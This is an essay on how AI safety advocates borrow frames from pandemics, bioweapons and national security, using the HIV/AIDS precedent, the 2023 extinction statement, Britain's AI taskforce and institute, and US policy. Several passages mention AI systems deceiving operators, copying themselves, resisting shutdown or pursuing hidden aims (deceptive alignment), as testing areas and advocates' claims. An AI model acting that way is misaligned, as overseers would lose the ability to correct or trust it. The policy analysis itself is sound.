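# How AI safety advocates present their aims through other crises, and what this gains and costs them

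## What it means to present one problem as part of another crisis

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, especially from systems more capable than today's. Its advocates include academic researchers, charities, and some politicians and employees of AI companies. Since 2023, many of them have presented their concern as part of an emergency that governments already recognise, such as a pandemic, an attack with biological weapons, rivalry with China, harm to children online or cyberattacks. All of these are usually familiar even to ministers who have never thought about machine intelligence. This approach can bring funding and legislation quickly, but it can also change their purpose.

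Advocates' demands vary, but four recur. They want developers to test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) before releasing them, and they want binding standards to replace voluntary promises, which companies can withdraw. Many want a public authority to have the power to block a model's release or stop its training. Some want slower development across the whole industry, so that safety research has time to catch up. Slower development is the most demanding of the four for a government, because it means restraining companies that have not yet done anything wrong.

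### Misuse and loss of control

Two dangers motivate these demands. Misuse is harm that people do with an AI system, for instance by building a weapon with its help. Loss of control is harm that AI systems do by acting against the intentions of their developers and users. Either could in principle become an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

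Misuse of AI involves a human culprit, and police forces, intelligence services and customs officers have long experience with terrorists and smugglers. Their usual remedies also work, up to a point, with AI. Developers can check who their customers are, train models to refuse certain requests and protect the model files from theft. Researchers can also measure the danger by giving one group of people a model and another group internet search, setting both the same task and comparing the results. They call the difference uplift.

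Loss of control can occur without anyone intending harm. The company may obey the law and the customer may mean well, but the system may still pursue something neither of them wanted. Checking customers does not help, because the harm may begin inside the company before any release. Tests may also miss the problem, because the system may behave differently when it is being tested.

Misuse and loss of control justify different laws, though testing models before release helps against both if the testers look for both. A government that worries only about terrorists can require stronger safeguards on the models and has little reason to slow the industry down. Advocates who argue only from misuse may therefore persuade the government and still not get the measures they wanted against loss of control.

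### Frames, bridges and windows

The communication scholar Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame something is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. The selection favours a certain definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. His example was the cold war frame in American news, in which a civil war abroad was the problem, communist rebels the cause, "atheistic aggression" the judgement, and American support for the other side the remedy.

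Entman cited an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky as evidence that this matters. They told people that a disease would probably kill 600 Americans and offered two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent of the subjects chose the certain option. When the psychologists described the same programmes by the number who would die, so that the certain option became 400 deaths, only 22 percent chose it.

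In that experiment only the wording changed. A borrowed frame is one that people take from an already recognised crisis and apply to a different problem. This changes more than the wording, because it also carries over the old crisis's cause and remedy, which may be wrong for the new problem.

What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Entman pointed to the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, in which politicians argued over two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, going to war soon or trying sanctions first. Negotiation was outside this frame. Journalists did not treat it as newsworthy, so it gained few supporters and politicians felt no pressure to consider it. Proposals to slow AI development could be ignored in the same way in a debate about how to keep models away from terrorists. Entman also cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it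 influenced the audience, because readers and listeners bring their own ideas.

The sociological paper *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Rochford and colleagues, 1986) describes four ways an organisation can recruit supporters by bringing its outlook into line with theirs. It draws on fieldwork in two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighbourhood groups. An organisation can strengthen beliefs that possible supporters already hold, take on concerns of theirs that lie outside its original purpose, or try to replace their understanding of an issue altogether. It can also link its cause to another that has its own supporters, so that they come to back both. This is called frame bridging, and it is the least demanding of the four because the two groups already see the matter in compatible ways and lack only a connection.

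*The history of AIDS exceptionalism* (Smith and Whiteside, 2010) recounts how the gay rights movement and public health officials both opposed compulsory measures such as quarantine during the AIDS crisis of the 1980s. Their reasons overlapped but were not identical. The movement wanted to protect infected people from discrimination, while officials feared that stigma would keep people at risk away from tests and clinics. Each partner in a bridge like this keeps its own cause in view. When a cause borrows another's frame, there may be no partner, and the newer cause can disappear inside the older one.

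John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is about how timing affects which issues reach the top of the agenda in Washington. Kingdon described three largely separate streams: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists work on, and politics, meaning elections, changes of government and the public mood. Occasionally a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide for a short period, called a policy window, in which policy can change. People he called policy entrepreneurs push the streams together, and they often have a proposal long before the problem they finally attach it to arises.

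Advocates present AI safety as part of another crisis partly because they cannot choose which disaster will happen, but they can have a bill ready that mentions it. But policy windows close, and Kingdon thought this often happened because the people involved believed they had dealt with the problem. Legislators who pass a law on AI and biological weapons may feel that they have dealt with AI as a whole.

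### Security as a special kind of frame

Threats to national survival differ from other crises a campaigner might invoke because governments may take exceptional measures against them. The theory of securitisation comes from *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts exceptional measures against it. Someone with standing claims that something valuable is in danger, and the audience decides whether to believe the claim.

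Describing something as a threat to survival is only a "securitising move". Buzan and his co-authors wrote that "the issue is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such" (quoted in Rushton, 2009, *HIV/AIDS and Security in the UN System*). The audience depends on the measure in question, such as a parliament for a budget or a council of states for a resolution. Some scholars add a further test. The criteria in *Securitizing HIV/AIDS*, a study of AIDS policy in China, also include a visible change in money, policy or practice after the claim. Meeting these tests does not show that a danger is real, and a warning about a real danger can fail them.

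The effect of security language depends on whether it presents AI as a threat or a risk. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) drew this distinction in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, which examined 25 American texts on AI from government, technical organisations and the press. Presenting AI as a threat means identifying an adversary and treating the matter as urgent, which makes secrecy or unconstrained action acceptable. Presenting it as a risk means identifying conditions that could lead to harm and responding with precautions such as safety margins, monitoring and rules.

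They also counted how often themes occurred together. "Regulation" occurred with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" seven times and with "adversary" once. "Risk" was more common overall, with 1,135 occurrences against 255 for "adversary", but that difference is too small to explain the gap between 66 and one. "Militarisation", by contrast, occurred with "adversary" 18 times.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells go on to argue that risk language leads to better policy, but the counts do not establish this, because they describe wording and two researchers chose the texts. Still, the pattern should worry anyone who wants regulation and is thinking of arguing for it in terms of enemies, for instance by presenting AI as a contest with China.

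### What an existing emergency supplies

Suppose that a small group has persuaded an official that its new problem belongs under an old heading. What does it gain, in practice?

The first benefit of presenting a problem as part of another crisis is a familiar vocabulary. An official can describe the problem in a memo that colleagues will understand without a tutorial. Entman, following the sociologist William Gamson, noted that once a term is widely accepted, a speaker who uses a different one may lose credibility or not make sense to the audience. The familiar terms are therefore also a constraint, since anyone who later wants to discuss the part of the problem they don't cover has to start again.

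Presenting a problem as part of an established crisis also brings in experts whose credentials governments already accept, including professors, former officials and members of advisory committees. A minister can rely on them, but they will judge only what they are trained to judge. A virologist can say whether a model's answer would help someone grow a virus, but has no special knowledge of whether the model might deceive its developers.

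Presenting a problem as part of another crisis also gives it an agency with staff, a head who can get a meeting, and a duty to act. This was an explicit reason for presenting AIDS as a security issue. The political scientist Dennis Altman, whom Rushton quotes, observed that calling AIDS a health issue confined it to one ministry, often a weak one, while calling it a security issue made it a top concern. In 2000, the Clinton administration gave the National Security Council the lead on AIDS, the first time the council had handled an epidemic.

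An agency has a budget line. A new programme needs its own vote in the legislature, but officials can often enlarge an existing one or redirect part of it. The Clinton administration asked Congress for $254 million for AIDS that year, twice the previous level.

Advocates of a new cause find legal powers the hardest thing to get, so these are what they are most tempted to borrow. Governments already have powers to inspect laboratories, restrict exports, classify information and seize dangerous goods. But legislators wrote each power for a particular purpose. An export restriction on a component, for example, doesn't authorize anyone to stop a company from training a model domestically.

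Presenting a new problem as part of an established crisis works best when the institutions that handle that crisis would also deal with the new problem through their usual work. If they would deal with only part of it, the rest is left without an office, a budget or anyone to advocate for it.

### HIV/AIDS at the Security Council

The attempt to present HIV/AIDS as a security threat is old enough that we can now see its results. By the late 1990s, drugs had turned AIDS into a chronic illness in rich countries, and interest there had faded. Africa's epidemic had never received much attention. Smith and Whiteside report that in 1990 and 1991 only 6 percent of world spending on HIV prevention went to developing countries.

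On 10 January 2000 the UN Security Council met to discuss AIDS in Africa, with the American vice president, Al Gore, presiding, according to the record of the Council's *4087th Meeting* (2000). The Council had never before discussed a health issue as a threat to peace and security, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Debate on Impact of AIDS On Peace and Security* (2000). The debate had more than 40 speakers and lasted more than seven hours. Kofi Annan, the secretary-general, said that AIDS in Africa was no less destructive than war, because it overwhelmed health services, killed teachers and nurses, left millions of orphans and so threatened political stability.

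The speakers used other arguments alongside security. In *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery by Vice President Al Gore* (2000), Gore opened with wasted schooling and a shrinking economy. Elsewhere he said that the disease struck at the military and subverted the forces of order. An American intelligence estimate on infectious disease from the same year reinforced the point.

Over the next few years, writers described how the virus could destabilize states. They argued that soldiers would fall ill, weakening armies, and that civil servants would die faster than governments could replace them. Orphans would grow up outside any social order and become recruits for rebels and terrorists. War would then spread the virus further, and peacekeepers might carry it. P.W. Singer wrote, "Militaries could crumble, states could fall," in a 2002 article that Rushton quotes.

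*Securitizing HIV/AIDS* reports that many scholars think the presentation of HIV/AIDS as a security threat met every test: a leader's claim, acceptance by the audience, and new money and policy. The details of the audience's acceptance complicate this view. Richard Holbrooke, the American ambassador to the UN, drove the process. According to a press account that Rushton cites, he overcame opposition from Russia and China, whose representatives then sat through the January meeting in silence.

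In July 2000 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1308, which contains the often-quoted statement that the HIV/AIDS pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security" (UN Security Council, 2000). However, UN librarians catalogue *Resolution 1308 (2000)* as a text on HIV prevention training for peacekeeping personnel. Council members accepted a general statement and a narrow measure, well short of a licence for exceptional action.

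The large sums came from elsewhere. In 2001 Annan called for a "war chest" of $7–10 billion, and that year 189 nations agreed at the UN General Assembly that AIDS was a development issue of the highest priority. Governments and other donors set up the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria in 2002. In 2003 President George W. Bush pledged $15 billion to PEPFAR, the American programme for AIDS relief abroad.

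It is impossible to say precisely how much of this resulted from the security argument. Smith and Whiteside credit talk of global threats with drawing international attention to the epidemic, but they also describe other changes during the same period. Activists in South Africa, the United States and elsewhere were demanding treatment as a human right. The price of a year's drugs for one patient fell from more than $25,000 at first to about $10,000 by 2000 and below $100 by 2010. Donors also increased their total aid, from $53.6 billion in 2000 to $61.1 billion in 2003. *The HIV-AIDS national security nexus*, a thesis on the history of the link, finds clear benefits where policymakers presented AIDS as a direct threat to national security and gave it priority. This suggests that the security argument helped, but leaders who were determined to act on AIDS may have been more inclined to call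 it a threat.

Smith and Whiteside, writing ten years after the January meeting, found little evidence for the predicted link between HIV prevalence and security problems. Tony Barnett and Gwyn Prins had already examined the claims for UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS programme, and concluded that the idea of a link between AIDS, orphans and terror was spreading regardless of the evidence. Alex de Waal's 2006 book is subtitled *Why there is no political crisis – yet*.

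The evidence for treating AIDS as a security threat was weak, but money still arrived and largely went to the disease. The number of people on treatment rose every year. This is an encouraging precedent for advocates of other neglected problems, but it depended on the borrowed aim and the original aim needing the same remedy. An official who cared only about armies and failing states would still have had to prevent infections and treat the sick, because there was no other way to get healthy soldiers and fewer orphans. In AI, misuse and loss of control often need different remedies.

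*Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (Elbe, 2006) gives the fullest account of what was lost by presenting the illness as a security threat. Elbe granted that security language could bring awareness and resources, but warned that it could also move the response away from civil society and towards military and intelligence organisations, which have the power to override the civil liberties of people with HIV. It made help a matter of narrow national interest, so donors might stop caring about the illness once it no longer affected them. It also gave governments a reason to treat their elites and armed forces first. Finally, describing the illness as an overwhelming threat worked against years of effort to have it seen as an ordinary condition that people could live with.

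Elbe thought securitisation theory could not settle whether advocates should drop the frame. He hoped that people who knew the dangers of the language would use it in ways that reduced them. He was describing what the language could allow. The worst of what he feared does not appear to have dominated, since the main recipients of new money were a health fund and a relief programme. But a threat frame puts at risk the rights of infected people, which the alliance of the 1980s had fought for.

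Some people also objected to the amount of money going to AIDS. In 2008 Roger England wrote in the *British Medical Journal* that HIV caused 3.7 percent of deaths but received 25 percent of international healthcare aid, and that this was damaging health systems. Others answered that AIDS money had improved access to other care in many poor areas. The argument was never really resolved, but in 2009 Britain's aid department shifted part of its AIDS funds to maternal and child health and to health systems, and the Global Fund grants recommended for funding totaled 35 percent less than the year before. The recession was one reason. Another may be that a problem funded as an emergency has to keep looking like one to keep its funding.

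### Five questions for each case

The AIDS case suggests what to ask wherever AI safety advocates have borrowed a frame.

- Who borrowed it? Advocates may have chosen the frame, but officials and companies may also have held that view already, in which case advocates cannot count the result as a gain from their choice of words.
- What did they obtain? A speech, a pledge, an agency and a statute are worth very different amounts. Annan's call for a war chest cost nobody anything until governments paid.
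- Which part of their aim fitted? With AI this usually means asking whether a measure would reduce misuse, loss of control or both.
- What dropped out? The test is to set the result beside the original demands for testing before release, binding standards, a power to halt a model and slower development, and to see which are missing.
- Who else could use the same words? Once the Security Council had dealt with AIDS as a matter of security, it could do the same with other diseases, and *Dimensions of Health Security* lists a resolution on Ebola in 2014. Health campaigners would welcome that. They would be less pleased with a defence minister who cited the same resolution on AIDS to put soldiers ahead of civilians in the queue for drugs.

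## Pandemics as the model: the 2023 extinction statement and Britain's AI taskforce

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Governments had just spent three years fighting Covid, so even officials who knew nothing about AI could understand what a priority on that scale involved.

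The 2023 extinction statement compares AI with pandemics only in importance. It contains no claim that an AI system would spread like a virus or help somebody make one, no probability, and no distinction between misuse and loss of control. Of the four elements Entman identified in a frame, the statement includes a problem and a judgement of how much it matters, but no cause or remedy.

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, argued in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before Covid, and that it was not too early to set up institutions so that AI would not catch people off guard. He added that countries had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and asked for the same effort on AI. Covid is a good argument for preparing early, but it is not evidence that there is something to prepare for. Before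 2020, epidemiologists could cite the influenza of 1918 and many smaller outbreaks, while AI safety advocates have no earlier extinction caused by a machine to cite.

### Who signed, and who objected

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* by the day it was published, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared a Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks. The third winner, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, did not sign, and neither did Meta's other leaders. The signatories also include an American congressman, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, the climate campaigner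 Bill McKibben and several professors at Chinese universities. Professors who study pandemics signed too, which carries some weight because they were well placed to object to the comparison with pandemics.

The extinction statement was deliberately short. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had the idea of making it a single sentence, and Hendrycks told Roose that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. People who disagreed about which dangers were real, or about what to do, could all sign it, and it was short enough for pollsters to put to the public word for word.

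The organisers also had the example of a March letter from another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in the development of the largest models. More than 1,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, but few came from the leading AI companies. The chief executives of those companies did sign the May statement, which made no demands. Some of them had proposals of their own. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported government licences for the makers of large models, and had just suggested, with two colleagues, an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The statement included none of these proposals, so a government could quote it in support of whatever policy it liked.

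Critics soon asked who gained from the warning. The headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) ended with the question of whether the warning was a marketing ploy. An executive who calls his product a possible threat to humanity is also telling investors how powerful it is. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru complained that some of the people raising the alarm had invested billions of dollars in the companies concerned. This suspicion is reasonable about the executives, but it doesn't fit Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely, and it fits professors with nothing to sell even less well.

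Other critics objected more to the focus on extinction than to anyone's motives. Some sceptics thought AI was too immature to threaten human existence, and worried more about biased and incorrect answers from 2023's systems. People at Human Rights Watch argued that scientists should concentrate on known harms instead of speculating about future ones.

The Center for AI Safety tried to bring these critics in through frame bridging. A week after the statement, it listed bias, misinformation and cyberattacks among the risks in its newsletter. It also backed proposals from the AI Now Institute, a research group known for criticising the power of technology companies. One would make developers legally liable for harm, and another would ensure that people could override an AI system's decisions.

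### What governments did with the sentence

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared the statement online and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". The tone changed more sharply in Washington. As the Center for AI Safety recalled in its newsletter about a week after the statement, the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI only a few months earlier. Now a federal research plan called for work on existential risk from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. A national research plan takes more than a week to write, so opinion in the administration must already have been moving before the statement.

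Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her State of the Union speech that September. She called for a global panel on AI, similar to the UN's climate panel, made up of scientists, technology companies and independent experts (ANSA, 2023).

Sunak (2023) also quoted the sentence in London the following month, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He then said that this was not a risk to lose sleep over, and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the technology's developers were giving the warning. He chose "not to rush to regulate", saying that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He announced a state institute to test AI models and proposed a panel of experts, taking the climate panel as his model, as von der Leyen had.

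Two prominent leaders had repeated in public that AI might cause human extinction, and both wanted a panel of experts to study it. In securitisation theory's terms, the audience took up the claim but did not accept any exceptional measure. The panel would first produce a report on the science, chaired by Bengio, that by design would make no policy recommendations.

### A vaccine taskforce for AI

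Five weeks before the extinction statement, Britain had borrowed from the pandemic response in a more practical way. On 24 April 2023 ministers announced £100 million to start a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large general-purpose systems such as those behind ChatGPT. Ministers wrote in the government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* that they were modelling the new body on the Covid Vaccine Taskforce.

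The announcement devoted more space to growth than to safety. The taskforce would give Britain "sovereign" capability in foundation models, encourage their use across the economy and help make the country a science and technology superpower by 2030. The money would go on infrastructure for these models and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers did not mention extinction, and they valued safety and reliability largely because businesses and the public would then trust the technology enough to use it.

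By 18 June the emphasis had shifted towards safety. Ministers appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of an annual report on AI, as the taskforce's chair, and made safety research a key focus in the run-up to an international summit that autumn. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* repeated the vaccine comparison and explained that the chair would have "the same agility and delegated authority" as the vaccine programme, so that he could take decisions quickly. He would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. AI companies had also promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models.

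Ministers used the pandemic comparison in both April and June, but for different purposes. It can therefore explain how they set up the taskforce, with an outside chair, a short reporting line to the prime minister and funding from the start, but not why the taskforce turned to safety. In the eight weeks between the two announcements, the extinction statement came out, as did news of a meeting where Sunak pressed AI companies to put guardrails in place. So advocates can claim some credit for the turn to safety, though the evidence is mostly the timing.

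AI safety advocates have a better claim to credit for the growth of the Frontier AI Taskforce over the summer. According to the taskforce's first progress report, published in September, the science and technology department had roughly 1,500 civil servants when Hogarth arrived in June, but only one researcher with experience of frontier AI, who had interrupted his doctorate to join. Eleven weeks later, the research team had more than 50 years of such experience combined. Some had worked at DeepMind and Microsoft, and others at the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety. The center also became a partner organisation, and Krueger joined to help plan the research.

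Hogarth (2023) reports in *Frontier AI Taskforce* that by 30 October the team had tripled its capacity and reached 150 years of combined experience. Adding up everyone's years makes a small team sound large, but government departments do not usually recruit a research team over one summer, so the vaccine model probably helped most with recruitment.

In April, ministers had talked about AI as a technology they wanted Britain to have. The September report also renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Hogarth justified by citing the dangers of the most capable models. For example, a model good enough at writing software could increase the threat of cyberattacks, and one good enough at biology could increase the threat of biological weapons.

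### Nothing to buy

The Vaccine Taskforce was less useful as a guide to what the new body should do. The government had set it up in 2020 to obtain vaccines against a disease that was already killing people every day. It could order doses from several manufacturers before anyone knew whose vaccine would work, and the public could judge it by whether the doses arrived. An AI taskforce had no equivalent product to order. In November 2023, the government admitted that the ability to develop powerful AI systems was running ahead of the ability to make them safe.

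The comparison had suited the original plan better, because a body that buys AI for hospitals and schools has suppliers and contracts, and can count what it delivers. After the taskforce turned to safety, it mainly produced knowledge about models that others had built.

Its bargaining position was also weaker. A drug company that wants a large government order has a reason to cooperate. The AI companies had promised access to their models but were not bound by contract to provide it, and Britain was not offering to buy anything they could not sell elsewhere.

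During Covid, voters could also see why the government was spending money quickly and taking risks with it, because hospitals were full. Comparing AI to the pandemic could not give ministers that justification. In 2023 there was no visible AI disaster, experts disagreed about whether there would ever be one, and the prime minister was reassuring people about the risk.

Ministers also compared the AI taskforce to only one part of the vaccine programme, the Vaccine Taskforce, which bought the doses. They left out the separate medicines regulator, which decided whether doctors could give the doses to anyone and could have refused. That regulator is a closer precedent for advocates who want a public authority with the power to block a model's release.

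### A permanent institute without powers

Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, at the end of the Bletchley Park summit. The taskforce's researchers became its first staff, and Hogarth stayed on as chair. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the department kept the taskforce's other work, which was to find uses for AI in public services and strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities. Advocates had gained a permanent body for safety research, six months after ministers announced a temporary one largely concerned with adoption.

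The taskforce's initial £100 million also changed purpose. In April, ministers had planned to spend it on infrastructure and public procurement, but Sunak later described it as more than any other country had spent on AI safety. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the technology secretary promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding each year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed that much public money. This condition may be awkward for a body that measures dangers, since reassuring results would make its budget harder to defend.

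The remit was broad. The institute's early tests would cover four areas:

- whether a model could help people do harm, for instance with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons;
- effects on society, including bias, discrimination, manipulation and damage to democracy;
- how well a model's safeguards stood up to attack;
- loss of control, including whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or resist attempts to intervene.

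The institute was not a regulator and had far less authority than this list might suggest. It would share information with companies voluntarily, would not declare any system safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. It met one of the advocates' four demands, testing before release, but only when a company agreed. It did not provide binding standards, a power to stop a model or slower development. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic welcomed the institute in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, unsurprisingly, since it could not compel them to do anything.

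In its first year, the AI Safety Institute evaluated 16 models, including tests of how they behave as autonomous agents, and ran experiments to measure uplift, or how much a model improves a person's ability to do a task. In November 2024 it reported that ten similar bodies now belonged to an international network. It also said that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which would give it more power and independence.

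Krueger had left by then, in early 2024, after about six months. He later explained why to Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*. He had hoped for a stronger reaction from governments to the extinction statement. He thought the institute's technical research and testing were inadequate to the danger, and that immature tests gave false assurance. Krueger believes that human extinction is more likely than not on the present course, and he wants governments to get rid of advanced AI chips and the means of making them, so a testing institute could hardly have satisfied him. But he also gave a reason that does not depend on his forecast. He had proposed the extinction statement, and he could not continue his public outreach or campaign on the statement while he worked inside government.

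### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the body would become the AI Security Institute. Labour had replaced the Conservatives in government the previous summer. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) gave his reasons for the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee.

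Kyle wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He had created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was dealing with through other programmes. Kyle presented these changes as part of a policy of encouraging AI, arguing that Britain could not seize the technology's opportunities without reducing its risks.

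In the institute's founding document, "AI security" had meant protecting AI systems from attackers who might disrupt them or steal from them, while "AI safety" covered all harm, deliberate or accidental. Kyle instead used "security" to mean national security. All his examples involved an adversary, as threat language usually does.

National security had been part of the institute from early on, however. Three of the seven members of the taskforce's first advisory board were security officials, including the director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. One of Sunak's main arguments for a state body was that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. Kyle made national security the institute's public identity and removed some of its other subjects.

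One of his critics, the fact-checking charity Full Fact, objected to the removal of bias and transparency. Andrew Dudfield, its head of AI, told UKTN that this was a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics. He warned that if the government stopped examining the data companies use to train their models, the most powerful internet platforms would make the decisions instead. A spokesperson for the department replied that bias and freedom of speech had never been priorities for the institute. The institute's founding document contradicts the claim about bias by listing biased outputs under its evaluation priorities, and Sunak had also named bias when he announced the institute. The department could have defended the change honestly by arguing that a small team should concentrate on dangers no other public body can study.

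The AI Now Institute was more worried about military use. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, had led one of the taskforce's first partnerships, on cybersecurity, when she worked at the consultancy Trail of Bits. Britain's renamed institute would work closely with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and Khlaaf feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would give AI systems approval for military use before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships, which was difficult because the British institute depended on companies for access to their models.

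The most direct objection from AI safety advocates was in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), by the Center for AI Policy, an American group. It objected that the new focus covered only harms with a clear perpetrator. AI systems had already shown deception and resistance to being shut down, it said, and they might fail in a power grid or on a battlefield without anyone intending harm. The group compared looking only at misuse to worrying about who was flying an aeroplane and ignoring whether the aeroplane was safe. It had little quarrel with the name, noting that Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security, and it called the merits of the work on bias debatable.

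The group published this on the day of Kyle's announcement, before his letter. The last paragraph of the letter partly answers it. Citing the international report that Bengio had led, Kyle wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the country could not ignore them. The first of these is the risk of losing control of AI. But he described it as a future problem, after a page about present-day criminals, and he announced no new team for it.

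### What remained after the change of name

Mando Rachovitsa, a specialist in human rights law at the University of Nottingham, later reviewed the institute's public materials in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*. She found that "societal impacts" had become "societal resilience" and that references to unequal outcomes and public accountability had been removed. She connects the change with American policy, since the United States renamed its own institute in June 2025. The two governments also proposed a new name for the international network of institutes, but its members rejected it. She concludes that the British and American bodies now focus only on security risks.

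Her evidence for the loss of the social subjects is good, but the word "only" is harder to accept for loss of control. In July 2026 the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) listed deceptive alignment among the institute's research topics, together with misuse and abilities that emerge unexpectedly in advanced models. Deceptive alignment means that a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. It needs no criminal or foreign enemy, so it is the kind of danger that the Center for AI Policy feared the institute would drop. The OECD's entry is a summary and is careless in places. It dates the renaming to January 2025 and describes it as a broadening of the mandate, without mentioning the exclusion of bias. It also does not cover how many people work on deception or what they have found. But it does show that the institute's work included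 the subject more than a year after the renaming.

Loss of control probably stayed in the remit when ministers narrowed it partly because the staff included specialists who could describe it as a security problem. Hogarth had hired people from organisations that study catastrophic risks from AI, and by October 2023 the taskforce was researching deceptive behaviour. For tests of social effects, he had brought in the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, on secondment. Fewer staff could make a similar case for bias, which Kyle had excluded by name.

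The renaming gave the institute no power to act on its findings. The OECD still listed it under advisory bodies, offices and processes twenty months after the institute reported plans for a statutory footing.

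## Bioweapons as the case for regulating AI

Biological weapons had been a leading argument for regulating AI in Washington well before Peter Kyle put them among the British institute's priorities. Very few people want to start a pandemic, and hardly any of those know how to make a dangerous virus. An AI model with a virologist's knowledge could give that skill to someone who has only the intention. Legislators can follow this argument without a theory of machine motives, because the intent to cause harm comes from a person.

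### Amodei's testimony

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the argument to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023, two months after signing the extinction statement. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he sorted the risks of AI by when they would arrive. Bias, misinformation and loss of privacy were already here. In two to three years, people might be able to misuse AI to cause large-scale destruction, particularly in biology. Later, highly autonomous systems might become hard to control and could, at the extreme, threaten humanity.

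Amodei asked the senators to concentrate on medium-term risks. He wrote that the long-term risks were "at least potentially real" but too abstract and distant for policymakers to tackle easily, and that it might be "best to approach them indirectly by addressing more imminent risks that serve as practice". Advocates seldom explain so openly why they present their aims through another problem. He was also predicting that governments that worked on biological misuse would be better prepared for loss of control.

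His evidence was a six-month study by Anthropic with biosecurity experts. It found that 2023 models could fill in some of the steps missing from search engines and textbooks, but incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that, if progress continued, models would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years, between mid-2025 and mid-2026. He gave only an outline of the findings and offered senators private briefings, so outsiders could not check the findings themselves. But the forecast had a date, and researchers could later test something close to it.

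Amodei wanted the law to require that new models pass safety tests during training and before release. He conceded that rigorous standards might slow AI development substantially, which "may be a necessary outcome". His position covers, in some form, all four of the advocates' usual demands. But he gave top priority to testing for weapons and other national security risks, and said the tests "could" also measure a model's capacity to escape control. The senators took up the weapons risk, as Reuters reported in *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*.

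### How weapons entered the legal definitions

Official definitions of dangerous AI soon included weapons, usually grouped as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN). President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required developers to report their training plans and safety test results to the Commerce Department for models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, more than any company was then known to have used. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic code, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Specialised biological models are much smaller than chatbots, so the higher threshold would have missed them.

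The order gave three examples of what would make a general-purpose model a serious security risk: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Loss of control came last, but the reporting duty applied to it as much as to the weapons. The order gave officials information but no power to block a release. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

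In April 2024 four senators, led by the Republican Mitt Romney, had proposed a stronger framework that would have required developers of the largest models to get a licence before release. This is close to the blocking power that many advocates want. But the licensing body would have considered only a model's safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, so a model that deceived its own developers could have passed if those safeguards were adequate. The framework never became law, and Romney left the Senate the following January.

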